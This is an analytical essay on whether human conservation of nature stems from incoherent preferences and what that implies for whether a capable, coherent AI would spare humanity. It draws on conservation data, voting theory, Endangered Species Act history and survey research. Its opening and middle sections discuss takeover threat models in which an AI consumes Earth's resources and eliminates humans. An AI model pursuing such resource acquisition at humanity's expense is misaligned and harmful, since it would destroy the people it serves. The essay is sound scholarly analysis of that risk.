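# Whether Human Conservation Depends on Incoherent Values, and What That Implies for AI

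## What is the argument from human incoherence?

The argument from human incoherence uses an explanation of why people leave some of nature alone to predict how artificial intelligence (AI) might treat humans. Humans dominate other species. They clear forests, farm some animals and have driven others to extinction, yet they also set land aside as reserves and leave timber and fish that they could take. One explanation is that people show this restraint because their preferences are too incoherent for anyone to pursue fully. An AI that was more capable than humans and had coherent preferences might lack this source of restraint, and so might not spare humans as humans spare gorillas.

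People already use humans' treatment of animals to predict what might happen to humans, and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has drawn opposite lessons from it. In *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, Axios quoted him as saying that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it "pushed all the other ones into ...". He warned that the same could happen to humans. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk was more hopeful, arguing that an AI would gain only a minuscule number of extra robots by eliminating humanity and that humans are more interesting than rocks. Patel objected that whatever an AI could turn humans into might be more interesting still. Neither lesson is worth much without an explanation of why gorillas have any habitat left, because only some reasons for restraint would carry over to a stronger agent.

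Human restraint seems surprising given instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Its best-known advocates are Steve Omohundro, who wrote about it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about it in 2012 (Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). A robot that has been destroyed can neither fetch coffee nor make paperclips, and land and timber help with nearly any goal. On a simple reading, a dominant agent would therefore take everything useful, but humans, the only dominant species anyone has been able to observe, do not.

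Tarsney tests the thesis by imagining an agent with randomly drawn goals and asking whether most such goals would make it rational to seek power. The test shows that the thesis is partly true. Often nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals, and in those cases the thesis predicts little. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Humanity's power over other species is about the closest historical example, so one would expect humans to take from them more thoroughly than in other cases.

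In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that something can be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it, and that agents can pursue it without going to catastrophic lengths. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In this example, an agent holds back because it has several goals, and those goals need not be incoherent.

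### The four premises

The argument from incoherence offers a different account of the holding back. It runs as follows:

1. Humans forgo resources in order to spare other species.
2. They do so because their preferences are incoherent.
3. More capable agents come under pressure to become coherent.
4. A coherent agent would leave nothing for restraint.

Therefore a sufficiently capable AI would not spare humans as humans spare other species.

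An agent is coherent when its preferences are consistent enough that it can be described as maximizing expected utility. That means giving each possible outcome a value, averaging the values of each action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and choosing the action with the highest average. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. No assignment of values fits these circular preferences, and a trader could use them as a "money pump" by charging the shopper a little for each swap around the circle. The shopper's preferences would be coherent if the last one were reversed, so that apples ranked above quinces.

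Coherence is easy to confuse with single-purposeness, the degree to which all of an agent's activities serve one goal. A runner who eats, sleeps and chooses friends for the sake of the next marathon is single-purposed. A parent who divides a salary between rent, piano lessons and charity is not, but may still be coherent if the trade-offs stay consistent. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein uses "coherence" for something close to single-purposeness. When he calls humans a "hot mess" (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023), part of his complaint is that they pursue no consistent goal. Someone could accept that complaint and still deny that human preferences are cyclic, as they would be if a person preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

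A resource maximizer is an agent that always prefers more matter, energy or money to less and gives no weight to anything that would limit its taking them. The miser of folklore, who pockets every coin within reach no matter who needs it, is close to this. Slack is room to act in ways that do not serve an agent's strongest goals. Suppose a gardener wants vegetables in every yard of the garden but never gets round to the far corner, where a hedgehog has moved in. The hedgehog survives there even though the gardener never decided to spare it. According to the second premise, much of wild nature survives in the same way, because humans are too incoherent to pursue their strongest goals everywhere.

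No single paper makes the whole argument, and people who accept one step often do not accept the next. Hardly anyone disputes that humans spare something. The closest published claim to the second premise is in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They respond to the hope that AIs might preserve humans as humans preserve nature. They write that the human drive to conserve is spotty. For example, people rally to save pandas while the giant earwig dies out with little notice, and many would gladly be rid of malaria mosquitoes. They also find internal conflicts in the drive, but they conclude that an AI with a similarly inconsistent drive might preserve an edited version of humanity, with loneliness or music removed. They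 do not claim that this inconsistency is what stops people from taking more.

One has to borrow a mechanism that could do that from a discussion of AI systems. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, contrasts utility maximizers with what she calls pseudo-agents, which push towards a goal in many circumstances but don't seize every effective opportunity to reach it. Humans, on her account, are pseudo-agents at best. If people pursue land and money in this patchy way, they will leave some land untaken. AI Impacts gives the example of a company that cycles through three chief executives who value everything differently, each wasting effort on undoing the last one's policies. The company gets less far in any direction than one with a single plan. This is a problem for the second premise, because patchiness weakens every project, including conservation. For example, a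 government with such slack might protect a wetland in one decade and drain it in the next.

On the third premise, AI Impacts accepts that there is some pressure towards coherence but thinks it may often be too weak to matter. Tarsney doubts that optimization will eliminate agents that do not maximize expected utility.

### Other reasons to spare a species

Incoherence is one of several possible explanations for why humans conserve animals. Two others appear in *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), the best-known use of the animal record in the AI debate. Soares imagines an objector who points out that humans have not killed all the cows. He answers that people keep cows because nobody is yet skilled enough to rearrange a cow's parts into something more useful. If laboratories learn to culture meat cheaply, the number of cows may fall dramatically, as the number of horses did once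 there were cars. The objector replies that there are still plenty of horses, and Soares answers that this is because some humans care about horses and enjoy having them around.

The cows illustrate usefulness as a reason for restraint. This reason lasts only until the stronger party finds a better substitute, so growing capability tends to destroy it. Trade does not solve this problem. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. But Yudkowsky observes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that the principle assumes both parties go on existing, and a horse's work is not always worth the hay it needs to live.

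The remaining horses illustrate a conservation value, meaning a preference that other species go on existing, held for its own sake and not for their usefulness. The example is mixed, because enjoying a ride is a kind of use. Such a value can be real but very small. Greater capability threatens other species' usefulness to an agent, but it doesn't threaten this preference in the same way, because a richer agent can honour it at a smaller sacrifice. Restraint should therefore hold steady or grow, unless the agent's values change or it finds something it likes better than the original. Soares includes that last condition himself, saying that an AI that enjoys having humans around will spare them if it enjoys them more than whatever it could build from the same atoms.

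Humans may also spare species because they have plenty of everything and give up almost nothing by showing restraint. This explanation predicts that agents will show more restraint as they grow richer, and Musk relies on it when he argues that removing humanity would yield only a few more robots. Yudkowsky's essay argues against it. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose only that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault does not hand $77.18 to anyone who asks. He could spend it on something he wanted, but that would depend almost entirely on his wanting it and very little on the size of his fortune. This seems right, and it means that abundance alone cannot explain restraint, because an agent that gives up little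 by sparing something must still want to spare it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying under Soares's post, guessed that killing humans would add between a billionth and a trillionth to an AI's resources, so even a tiny preference about humans would outweigh the gain. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he, Soares and Oliver Habryka argue over whether an AI would have such a preference and keep it on reflection.

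The bleakest explanation for why humans leave some of nature alone is that they lack the power to exploit it. They may leave parts of the deep sea alone, for example, because they cannot yet mine them at a profit. If that is the reason, the apparent restraint will disappear as their abilities grow. Yudkowsky remarks that people who show no wish to rule the universe have never had the option, so we cannot infer that they wouldn't want to. The strongest evidence of restraint therefore comes from cases where people clearly could have taken more.

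The incoherence explanation makes a different prediction from the others. If humans spare animals because their values are incoherent, a more capable agent with equally incoherent values should still spare some, and the danger comes when it makes its preferences more coherent. The argument therefore needs its third premise, whereas the explanations from usefulness and lack of power predict a grim outcome from greater capability alone. All five explanations can be true at once, even of the same species. The second premise therefore requires incoherence to account for a good part of what humans spare, which signs of incoherence in how people treat animals are not enough to show.

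### From coherent to insatiable

The fourth premise has a gap even if the other three hold. A resource maximizer would leave no room for restraint, but the premise is about coherent agents, which need not be resource maximizers. Tarsney notes that expected utility maximization is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. AI Impacts makes the stronger claim that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since some utility function ranks that history above all others. An agent that prefers a standing forest to timber can therefore leave the forest alone without being incoherent.

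Suppose an agent holds resources R and would have to give up an amount c to spare a species, whose survival it values at v. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it spares the species when v is greater than c. If each extra unit matters less the more it has, so that its utility grows with the logarithm of R, then sparing the species lowers its utility by about c/R (for c much smaller than R), and it spares the species when v is greater than c/R. For this second agent, any positive v is enough once R is large enough. Both agents are coherent. If v is zero, neither spares the species however rich it becomes, which is Yudkowsky's point about Arnault.

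Utility maximization could link coherence to insatiable appetite. Grace thinks that, for many utility functions, it leads quickly to an interest in controlling everything. For example, if one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes, they could settle on red cubes, but they would probably still compete for energy, because either project might fail for lack of it. She makes exceptions for agents that are easily satisfied and agents that care only about the near future. Yudkowsky doubts that the first exception would last, because a lazy agent might find that building a tireless servant took the least effort. He also expects training to produce utility functions with perhaps a hundred strange components, at least one of which could always be satisfied slightly better with a little more energy.

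If all of that is true, the agent has an open-ended appetite for resources. But a resource maximizer must also give no weight to anything that would limit its taking, and that does not follow. A utility function with a hundred pieces could include one that favours living things, and an agent with such a piece might want all the sunlight except Earth's share. Yudkowsky and Soares have separate grounds for expecting no such piece, or none that would do humans any good. Soares holds that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend). That claim is about what AIs will value and does not depend on human incoherence, which Soares never mentions in his argument from the cows and horses.

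The fourth premise is defensible in a weaker form: a coherent agent would show restraint only if it valued what the restraint protects. A coherent gardener would therefore evict the hedgehog, which survives now because the actual gardener does not follow through. The donkeys would stay in their sanctuary, because the parent is paying for them on purpose.

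## How much do humans spare, and do competing interests explain it?

In August 2026, protected and conserved areas covered 18.45% of the world's land and inland waters and 10.03% of its sea, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*, a database of what governments, landowners and communities report. About one percentage point of the land figure comes from places that are not officially parks or reserves but whose managers still conserve nature, as the keepers of a sacred grove might. Between 2020 and 2024, governments added 629,000 square kilometres of land and inland waters and 1.77 million square kilometres of sea, as Protected Planet (2024) reported. Their target for both is 30% by 2030.

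Much of this protected area is open to use. Only 3.3% of the ocean is off-limits, according to CMScoms' *10% of the ocean is now protected* (2026), so people may still fish in or otherwise use about two-thirds of the protected sea. Assessors have evaluated the management of protected areas covering just 1.3% of the ocean, according to the 2024 report cited by WeAreAquaculture. On land, official categories range from strict reserves that exclude nearly everyone to areas where villagers graze cattle and cut timber.

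Protected land is also often land that few people wanted. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff, in *High and Far* (2009), studied the protected areas of 147 countries and found that they were disproportionately on high ground, on steep slopes and far from roads and cities. Making a glacier into a park takes no land from farmers, so the 18% figure overstates what humans have given up.

The record on species is mixed too. By 3 December 2026, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of species at risk, had assessed 180,090 species and classed 50,633 (28%) as threatened, according to Hooray News' *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status* (2026). Known extinctions are far fewer. World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019) gives the list's total since 1500 as 873, under 1% of the species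 then assessed. This is a minimum, because a species can vanish before anyone describes it. According to Fräßdorf's *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct* (2026), the July 2026 update added 15 animals, most of them lost decades ago, including three small Australian marsupials that zoologists did not describe until 2023.

Many of these animals died out without anyone wanting them or even noticing them. Australia has lost more than 40 mammal species since European settlement, and imported cats and foxes did much of the killing. In Romania, people pumped so much groundwater that a warm lake dried up in 2014, and a snail that lived nowhere else died out. According to the argument from incoherence, patchy attention spares species, but here it led to an extinction.

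### What people pay

The UN Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* estimated that governments and businesses spent about $220 billion in 2023 on protecting, restoring and sustainably managing nature. That was about 0.2% of world output, which was about $106 trillion that year. *Financing Nature* (2020), by Andrew Deutz and colleagues, used a different definition and put spending on biodiversity at $124–143 billion in 2019, or about 0.15% of that year's output.

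Governments spend far more on subsidies that harm nature, usually without meaning to harm it. The same UN report put these subsidies, which include support for fossil fuels and intensive farming, at about $2.4 trillion, which is 2.3% of world output and eleven times the conservation figure. They are also 600 times the international funding gap of $4 billion a year cited by HAC for Nature and People, an alliance of governments that supports the 30% target.

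It is hard to know how much of the $220 billion reflects a conservation value, because mangrove swamps also protect houses from storms and national parks also sell tickets. But if only a tenth of the money went to species for their own sake, that would still be two parts in ten thousand of world output, far more than the one in a million or one in a trillion in Paul Christiano's argument about AI.

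Some conservation projects are hard to explain by usefulness. The numbat, a small striped marsupial that eats termites, is not farmed and does next to nothing for people. By the late 1970s foxes and cats had reduced it to about 300 animals. Australians have since controlled the predators, fenced reserves and bred numbats at Perth Zoo, and there are now 2,000 to 3,000. People keep paying to protect numbats but have not paid to return them to much of their original range. Fräßdorf notes that they occupy about 0.04% of it and could quickly decline again if the predator control stopped.

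### Do richer and stronger societies spare more?

Comparisons between countries don't clearly show that rich, technically advanced countries protect less than poor ones, as we would expect if greater capability removed restraint, or that they protect more, as we would expect if abundance produced it. In *Relative efforts of countries to conserve world's megafauna* (2017), Peter Lindsey and colleagues scored 152 countries on what they did for large animals, allowing for differences in wealth. Botswana, Namibia and Tanzania ranked highest. In February 2026 Madagascar, one of the world's poorest countries, created 21 protected areas covering 1.82 million hectares. But official figures are an unreliable basis for ranking countries. Our World in Data (2026) warns that data quality varies widely and that many countries underreport what they protect.

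Britain illustrates two larger problems with the comparison. The British cleared most of their forest and killed off their wolves and bears centuries ago, so they no longer face the choice that Tanzania's government faces over lions. Woodland has since grown from about 5% of the country early in the twentieth century to about 13%, but Britain imports around four-fifths of its wood, so some of its restraint at home depends on people felling trees elsewhere.

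Alex Wiebe and David Wilcove measured this kind of displacement in *Global biodiversity loss from outsourced deforestation* (2025). They traced the forest cleared abroad to supply 24 rich countries between 2001 and 2015, and worked out how much habitat forest animals lost as a result. On average, each country's consumption did 15 times as much damage abroad as at home. A country can therefore look more restrained as it grows richer just because it buys its timber and beef abroad.

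Wealth also funds both conservation and the activities that harm biodiversity. Anthony Waldron and colleagues, in *Reductions in global biodiversity loss predicted from conservation spending* (2017), estimated that conservation spending had reduced biodiversity loss by a median of 29% per country across 109 countries between 1996 and 2008. In their model, economic and agricultural growth increased the loss.

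The logarithmic agent from the previous section, which places a small but real value on conservation, will give up at most vR to spare a species. That is a fixed share of its resources, so the limit doubles when its wealth doubles. An agent that values resources in proportion to their amount will never give up more than v, however rich it becomes. To tell which agent humanity resembles, we would need decades of conservation spending figures that use a single definition, with the damage done abroad to produce imports subtracted.

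The history of the sei whale avoids some of these problems because it follows the same hunters over time. *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* (Nitnaware, 2026) describes how better technology made offshore whaling more efficient, and how hunting of the species peaked between the 1950s and the 1970s. Greater capability led to more killing, as pessimists would expect. Then governments banned the hunt across most of the whale's range, and the IUCN estimates that the number of mature animals has risen from about 15,000 in the mid-1970s to about 45,000, still 50–70% below the 1956 level. Whalers today have better ships than their grandfathers had, so inability to hunt does not explain the recovery. But by the time of the bans, sei whales were scarce and cheaper oils had replaced whale oil in most of its uses, so governments gave up much less than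 they would have in 1956.

Something similar may be happening on the deep seabed. Of 201 mollusc species that live only at hydrothermal vents, the IUCN classes 125 as threatened, largely because of planned mining. More than 30 others are safe for now because they live in marine protected areas where governments have banned mining. Governments made these bans before anyone was able to mine there, so they gave up little. The bans will be a better test of restraint once mining is profitable.

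*AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, assumes that abundance will end the competition between conservation and other uses of land. By 2036 in the scenario, robots work in a few industrial zones, many people live in huge towers, and "historic and nature preserves" cover the remaining 99% of the world. The preserves include Paris and San Francisco as well as Yosemite. Heavy industry is moving into space, so it no longer needs Earth's surface. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, an essay about the scenario, asks who decides what to preserve and who pays for it, since parks and old buildings need constant upkeep. One reader replied that an early superintelligence would probably need less than 1% of the planet's surface, so land would not be scarce.

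Both may be right. Abundance makes preserves easy to set aside, but someone must still want them, and the scenario does not explain why those people would get their way. Another reader suggested that inhabited places already work like preserves because zoning laws make it so hard to build. On this view, San Francisco's old streets survive partly because so many people can block a building project.

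### Loggers, farmers and hikers

That suggestion involves a different kind of incoherence, in which the public's preferences about a forest are inconsistent even though each person's may be consistent.

Imagine three equally large groups deciding what to do with a forest. Loggers would most like to log it, would accept a farm, and like keeping it least. Farmers want to farm it, and would rather keep it than log it. Hikers want to keep it, and would rather log it than farm it, perhaps because trees grow back. The groups vote on two options at a time:

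| Choice | Loggers | Farmers | Hikers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log or farm | log | farm | log | log, 2–1 |
| Farm or keep | farm | farm | keep | farm, 2–1 |
| Keep or log | log | keep | keep | keep, 2–1 |

Logging beats farming, farming beats keeping, and keeping beats logging. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. The public has the same circular preferences as the shopper with the apples, pears and quinces, though none of its members does. (Experiments suggest that individuals value nature inconsistently too, but the cycle doesn't depend on it.)

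The forest's fate now depends on the voting rules. If any change needs everyone's consent, the hikers refuse and the forest stands. If a simple majority is enough, loggers and farmers can turn it into a farm. Loggers and hikers can later replace the farm with a timber plantation, and farmers and hikers can then end the logging, but by that time the old forest is gone. A chair who sets the order of the votes can get any result. If the groups first choose between logging and farming, logging wins and then loses to keeping the forest. If they first choose between keeping the forest and logging it, keeping it wins and then loses to farming.

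In this story, making each person more coherent would change nothing, because they are all coherent already. Three coherent AIs with the same preferences and the same voting rules would get the same results. The forest would be in more danger if one logger, or one AI with a logger's preferences, could decide alone. That danger comes from concentrated power, which the third premise does not address.

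Disagreement alone does not save the forest, however. Without the hikers, both remaining groups prefer a farm to a forest, so the forest is cleared under either rule. Somebody has to want it kept, or at least prefer leaving it alone to letting a rival have it. Such rivalry can be enough, as in the Korean Demilitarized Zone, a strip about four kilometres wide between two hostile armies. It has become a refuge for cranes and other wildlife since 1953 because neither side can farm it or let the other do so.

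True voting cycles may also be rare. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political scientist Gerry Mackie re-examined the best-known claimed examples and rejected nearly all of them. But a rule that makes change difficult protects the status quo whether or not there is a cycle, so we can still learn from real institutions how much such rules matter.

### The Endangered Species Act

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids federal agencies to carry out, fund or authorise anything likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species. The Senate passed it 92 to 0. Its best-known test was over the Tellico Dam, which the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, was building on the Little Tennessee River. A zoologist found a small fish, the snail darter, there in 1973. The government listed it as endangered in 1975, but Congress kept funding the dam. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978),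 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that work on the nearly finished dam had to stop, because Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost".

Congress then amended the Act in 1978 to create the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the "God Squad", a group of senior officials who can grant exemptions when a project and a species cannot both survive. Early in 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Its economists found that the dam was not worth finishing even though most of the money was already spent. At the same meeting the committee exempted Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, on conditions meant to protect whooping cranes downstream. Later that year Tellico's supporters in Congress added a provision to a spending bill exempting the dam from the Act, and the TVA closed the gates in November.

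The snail darter survived even though the dam was built. Because authority over the dam was divided, the legal fight lasted years, which gave biologists time to move some of the fish to other rivers. Other biologists later found more populations, and the government removed the species from the federal list of endangered and threatened species in 2022.

Tellico fits the idea that different interests won at different points, since the outcome changed with who had the power to decide. But it doesn't clearly show that the incoherence was only between people. No senator voted against the Act in 1973, so the majority for the exemption in 1979 almost certainly included some who had voted for the Act. They may have cared about species in general and much less about this fish. That could be a consistent preference for saving species when that requires little sacrifice, or a real conflict within the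 same person.

The committee's next exemption, in 1992, allowed logging in the habitat of the northern spotted owl in Oregon, but the government withdrew it after a lawsuit. The committee did not meet again until 31 March 2026, when it took about fifteen minutes to exempt oil and gas extraction throughout the Gulf of Mexico, according to The Lens' *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico*. This was only the third exemption in nearly 50 years (Greene, 2026). The administration had itself found that the extraction was "likely to jeopardize the continued existence of the Rice's whale", a species that lives only in the Gulf and has perhaps fifty animals left.

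The rules explain much of the difference between Tellico and the Gulf. Under the Act, the committee must grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds that national security requires it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had asked for the Gulf vote "for reasons of national security" (Michigan Public, 2026). Nobody had used this provision before, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*. The economic test that had saved the snail darter for a few months therefore did not apply.

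Hegseth's reason was that environmentalists' lawsuits threatened energy supplies while the United States was at war with Iran (Brown, 2026, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*). Conservationists had slowed the industry with lawsuits, and their success gave the administration an argument for taking the question away from the courts.

The courts have left the exemption in place so far. In June 2026 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed a challenge to the government's 2025 analysis of the drilling because the exemption had made the analysis irrelevant. Jones (2026), in *Gulf Energy Development Ruling Raises Risks*, points out that the ruling left the scientific dispute unresolved. On 23 November another judge dismissed a direct challenge to the exemption because only an appeals court could hear it. According to Mike-DefendAnimals (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Gulf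 Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction*, the exemption's legality is still undecided, and the exemption order keeps some measures to limit harm.

Officials can also remove protection without the committee. After Texas sued over the listing of the dunes sagebrush lizard as endangered, the federal wildlife agency, by then under a new president, agreed to drop the listing. A judge approved the deal over the objections of the group that had sought the listing, according to Law360's *Texas Judge OKs Deal Cutting Lizard's ESA Listing*. The state and the federal government were opponents in court but wanted the same outcome, so involving two authorities did not protect the lizard. Environmental groups are also suing to restore a broader definition of "harm" to wildlife that had stood for 50 years, according to Law360's *ESA 'Harm' Rollback Defies 50-Year Precedent, Groups Say*.

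### Parks that shrink

Governments in other countries have also taken protection away. *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner et al., 2019) documents 3,749 cases in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018 in which a government shrank a protected area, abolished it or relaxed its rules. The governments removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres and weakened the rules on another 1.66 million. About 62% of the cases involved industrial-scale extraction or development, such as mining, oil or dams.

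These losses are fairly small compared with the total. Governments removed less area outright in 126 years than they added on land between 2020 and 2024, although the researchers could count only the cases they found. Getting rid of a park usually takes a new law or a signed order, and most parks last. A rule that favours the status quo helps a forest that is already a park but harms one that is already a logging concession, because the loggers can then refuse to change.

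Protection is less stable where one official can reverse it. President Obama created the Bears Ears National Monument in Utah in December 2016, President Trump cut it by about 85% a year later, and President Biden restored it in 2021. Each president may have had quite consistent views about Utah, but the government as a whole acted inconsistently.

Competing interests can thus explain why a particular forest is still standing and which species lose when the rules change, but they explain less of the numbat's survival. A deadlock can stop a dam or keep farmers out of a border zone. The numbat depends on people trapping foxes, mending fences and breeding animals in a zoo year after year, which requires somebody to want it to survive and keep paying for the work.

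## Are people's choices about nature incoherent, and does that help species?

Someone who keeps paying to protect numbats must value them in some way, but when researchers ask people how much they value wild animals, the answers are often inconsistent. Most of the evidence comes from contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state the most they would pay for something nobody sells, such as the survival of a species they will never see. The method became important in American law after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. A court ruling that year made it easier for governments to claim damages for the loss of such things, and Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to test whether the surveys were accurate.

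### Birds in oil ponds

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed 1,205 adults at two shopping malls near Atlanta. The shoppers read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that a new rule could make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets, which consumers would pay for through higher prices. About 400 shoppers read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 400 read 20,000, and the rest read 200,000. On average, the three groups were willing to pay $80, $78 and $88, respectively. The median was $25 in every group, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

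A second survey asked 1,607 shoppers about paying to limit the damage from oil spills. People who wrote down their own figure offered slightly more, on average, for a programme covering only small spills than for one covering all spills. Answers also depended heavily on the form of the question. Of the people asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% said yes, but only 3% of those who chose their own figure wrote $1,000 or more.

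The economist Peter Diamond proposed a test of whether answers like these are consistent. A person should be willing to pay as much for two things together as they would pay for the first alone, plus what they would pay for the second once they had the first (allowing for having a little less money by then). Suppose one person had given the average answers about the birds. To that person, the first 2,000 birds would be worth $80, or four cents each, and the other 198,000 would be worth $8, or about four thousandths of a cent each. Someone could hold these values without contradicting themselves, but it is hard to imagine anyone defending them.

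The shoppers may instead have been buying the satisfaction of helping, for which they would pay about the same however many birds were in the story. Their preferences would then be consistent, but they would not value conservation much.

The criticisms weaken the bird study but do not refute it. Exxon paid for the research, although Desvousges later wrote that the result was a surprise. Critics pointed out that the questionnaire also described the deaths as a share of all the birds on the route, and that this share was at most about 2% in every version. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, added in a foreword to the 2010 edition that each shopper surveyed saw only one number, whereas shoppers in a real market can compare what is on offer. When surveys show people several levels of damage, their answers tend to vary more with the amount of damage. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of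 Insensitivity to Scope*, Richard Carson (1997) reviewed the tests and found that in most of them people offered to pay more for a larger benefit.

In some surveys, the amount people offer to pay rises much less than the size of the benefit. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, cite one in which people offered four times as much to remove a drinking-water risk 600 times as large. In another, residents of four western states offered only 28% more to protect all 57 of the states' wilderness areas than to protect one. Kahneman and his colleagues think that people answer by picturing a typical case, perhaps an exhausted bird soaked in oil, and reporting how strongly they feel about it. On this view, the dollar figure expresses an attitude, which need not grow with the number of birds.

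If that is right, the surveys are poor evidence that people have incoherent preferences about birds, because they may not have measured preferences at all. The survey answers would still matter for conservation if people donate and vote the same way, since small emergencies would then attract about as much money as large ones.

Making people consistent would not clearly help the birds either. If people valued every bird equally, someone who would pay $88 for 200,000 birds would pay 88 cents for 2,000, and someone who would pay $80 for 2,000 would pay $8,000 for 200,000. Both are consistent, but the second would pay about 90 times as much for the same number of birds.

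### Dolphins or farm workers

People are more clearly inconsistent when they compare animals with human health. For *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) recruited 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum in the summer of 1991. The visitors read short headlines about public problems, each with a one-sentence remedy. Some said how much they would contribute to each remedy, as if filling in the donation box on a tax form. Others read that the budget would not cover two remedies and had to choose between them.

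One headline was about skin cancer among farm workers, with free medical checkups as the remedy, and another was about a threat to dolphins. Of the visitors who priced both, 40 offered more for the dolphins, 33 offered more for the checkups and 40 offered the same for each. Of those who had to choose, 42 picked the checkups and 16 picked the dolphins. Four other pairs also set human health or safety against animals or reefs:

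| Health or safety cause | Nature cause | Chose health / nature | Offered more for health / nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer checkups | Dolphins | 42 / 16 | 33 / 40 |
| Skin cancer checkups | Australian mammals | 72 / 31 | 33 / 36 |
| Myeloma, a blood cancer | Coral reefs | 60 / 50 | 20 / 46 |
| Earthquake safety | Spotted owl | 29 / 29 | 19 / 58 |
| Replacing lead paint | Elephants | 154 / 57 | 47 / 40 |

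Nature did better in every row when people set prices than when they chose, and the same was true of two further pairs about the view in national parks. The favourite did not always change, though. Lead paint beat the elephants under both methods, and the owl only tied when people chose. Across all seven pairs, 66% of choices favoured health, but of the people who offered different amounts for the two items in a pair, only 41% offered more for health.

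Kahneman and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a thing against others of its kind. Dolphins are very appealing compared with other animals, while skin cancer among farm workers is a fairly ordinary health problem. People consider that human health might matter more than animals only when they compare the two directly. As this account predicts, the difference between choosing and pricing disappeared when both causes were of the same kind. Visitors preferred treating diseased pines to protecting Spanish moss by 43 to 17 when they chose, and by 47 to 21 when they priced.

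The reversal is a problem for the view that people maximize expected utility. An agent that would pay more for the dolphins than for the checkups should also choose the dolphins over the checkups. Different groups of people did the two tasks, but the shift was too large and regular to be chance.

Kahneman and his colleagues suggest relying on the direct choice, because people who consider more are more likely to reach stable and rational decisions. If people became coherent in that way, the dolphins would lose. The dolphins do well because people consider them in isolation, and this is the best experimental support for the idea that incoherence protects animals.

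Even so, this comparison does not always lower what people offer for nature. In a later experiment with residents of Austin, Texas, people who priced the coral reefs first offered $45 on average, and people who priced them after the cancer offered $59. Offers for the cancer rose more when it came second, from $69 to $109.

People can offer far less for an environmental cause when they compare it with others. In one survey, people offered $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when they considered it alone. When they first set an amount for environmental programmes in general and then divided it up, they allotted the coast 29 cents. The rest of the money still went to other environmental programmes. Nobody could pay $85 for every worthy cause, so people would not really have given at least some of the $85.

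### Paying and accepting

The surveys so far ask what people would give. The second premise of the argument from incoherence is about what people refrain from taking, so the amount of money they would accept to let some part of nature go is more relevant. On average, people demand about three times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, and about six times as much for environmental goods.

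A large gap between what people would pay to save a species and what they would accept to lose it may be coherent, even though a similar gap for a coffee mug looks like status-quo bias, which means favouring the present state of affairs because it is the present one. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap can be large whenever a good has no close substitute. A family that earns $50,000 a year cannot pay a million dollars to save the last whales, but it might turn down a million dollars to let them die. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Public Goods*, a study of wetland conservation in northern Quebec, attributes part of the gap in earlier results to the design of the experiments, some of which gave people no good reason to answer truthfully.

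Whatever its cause, the gap can determine whether a valley is mined. Suppose that residents would pay at most $1 million to keep a mine out but would demand at least $6 million to let it in, and that the mine is worth $3 million to its owner. If the residents have to pay the company not to mine, they will offer too little and the mine will go ahead. If the company needs the residents' consent instead, it won't meet their price and the valley will survive. Status-quo bias saves the valley in this second case to the extent that the residents want $6 million only because the valley is already there.

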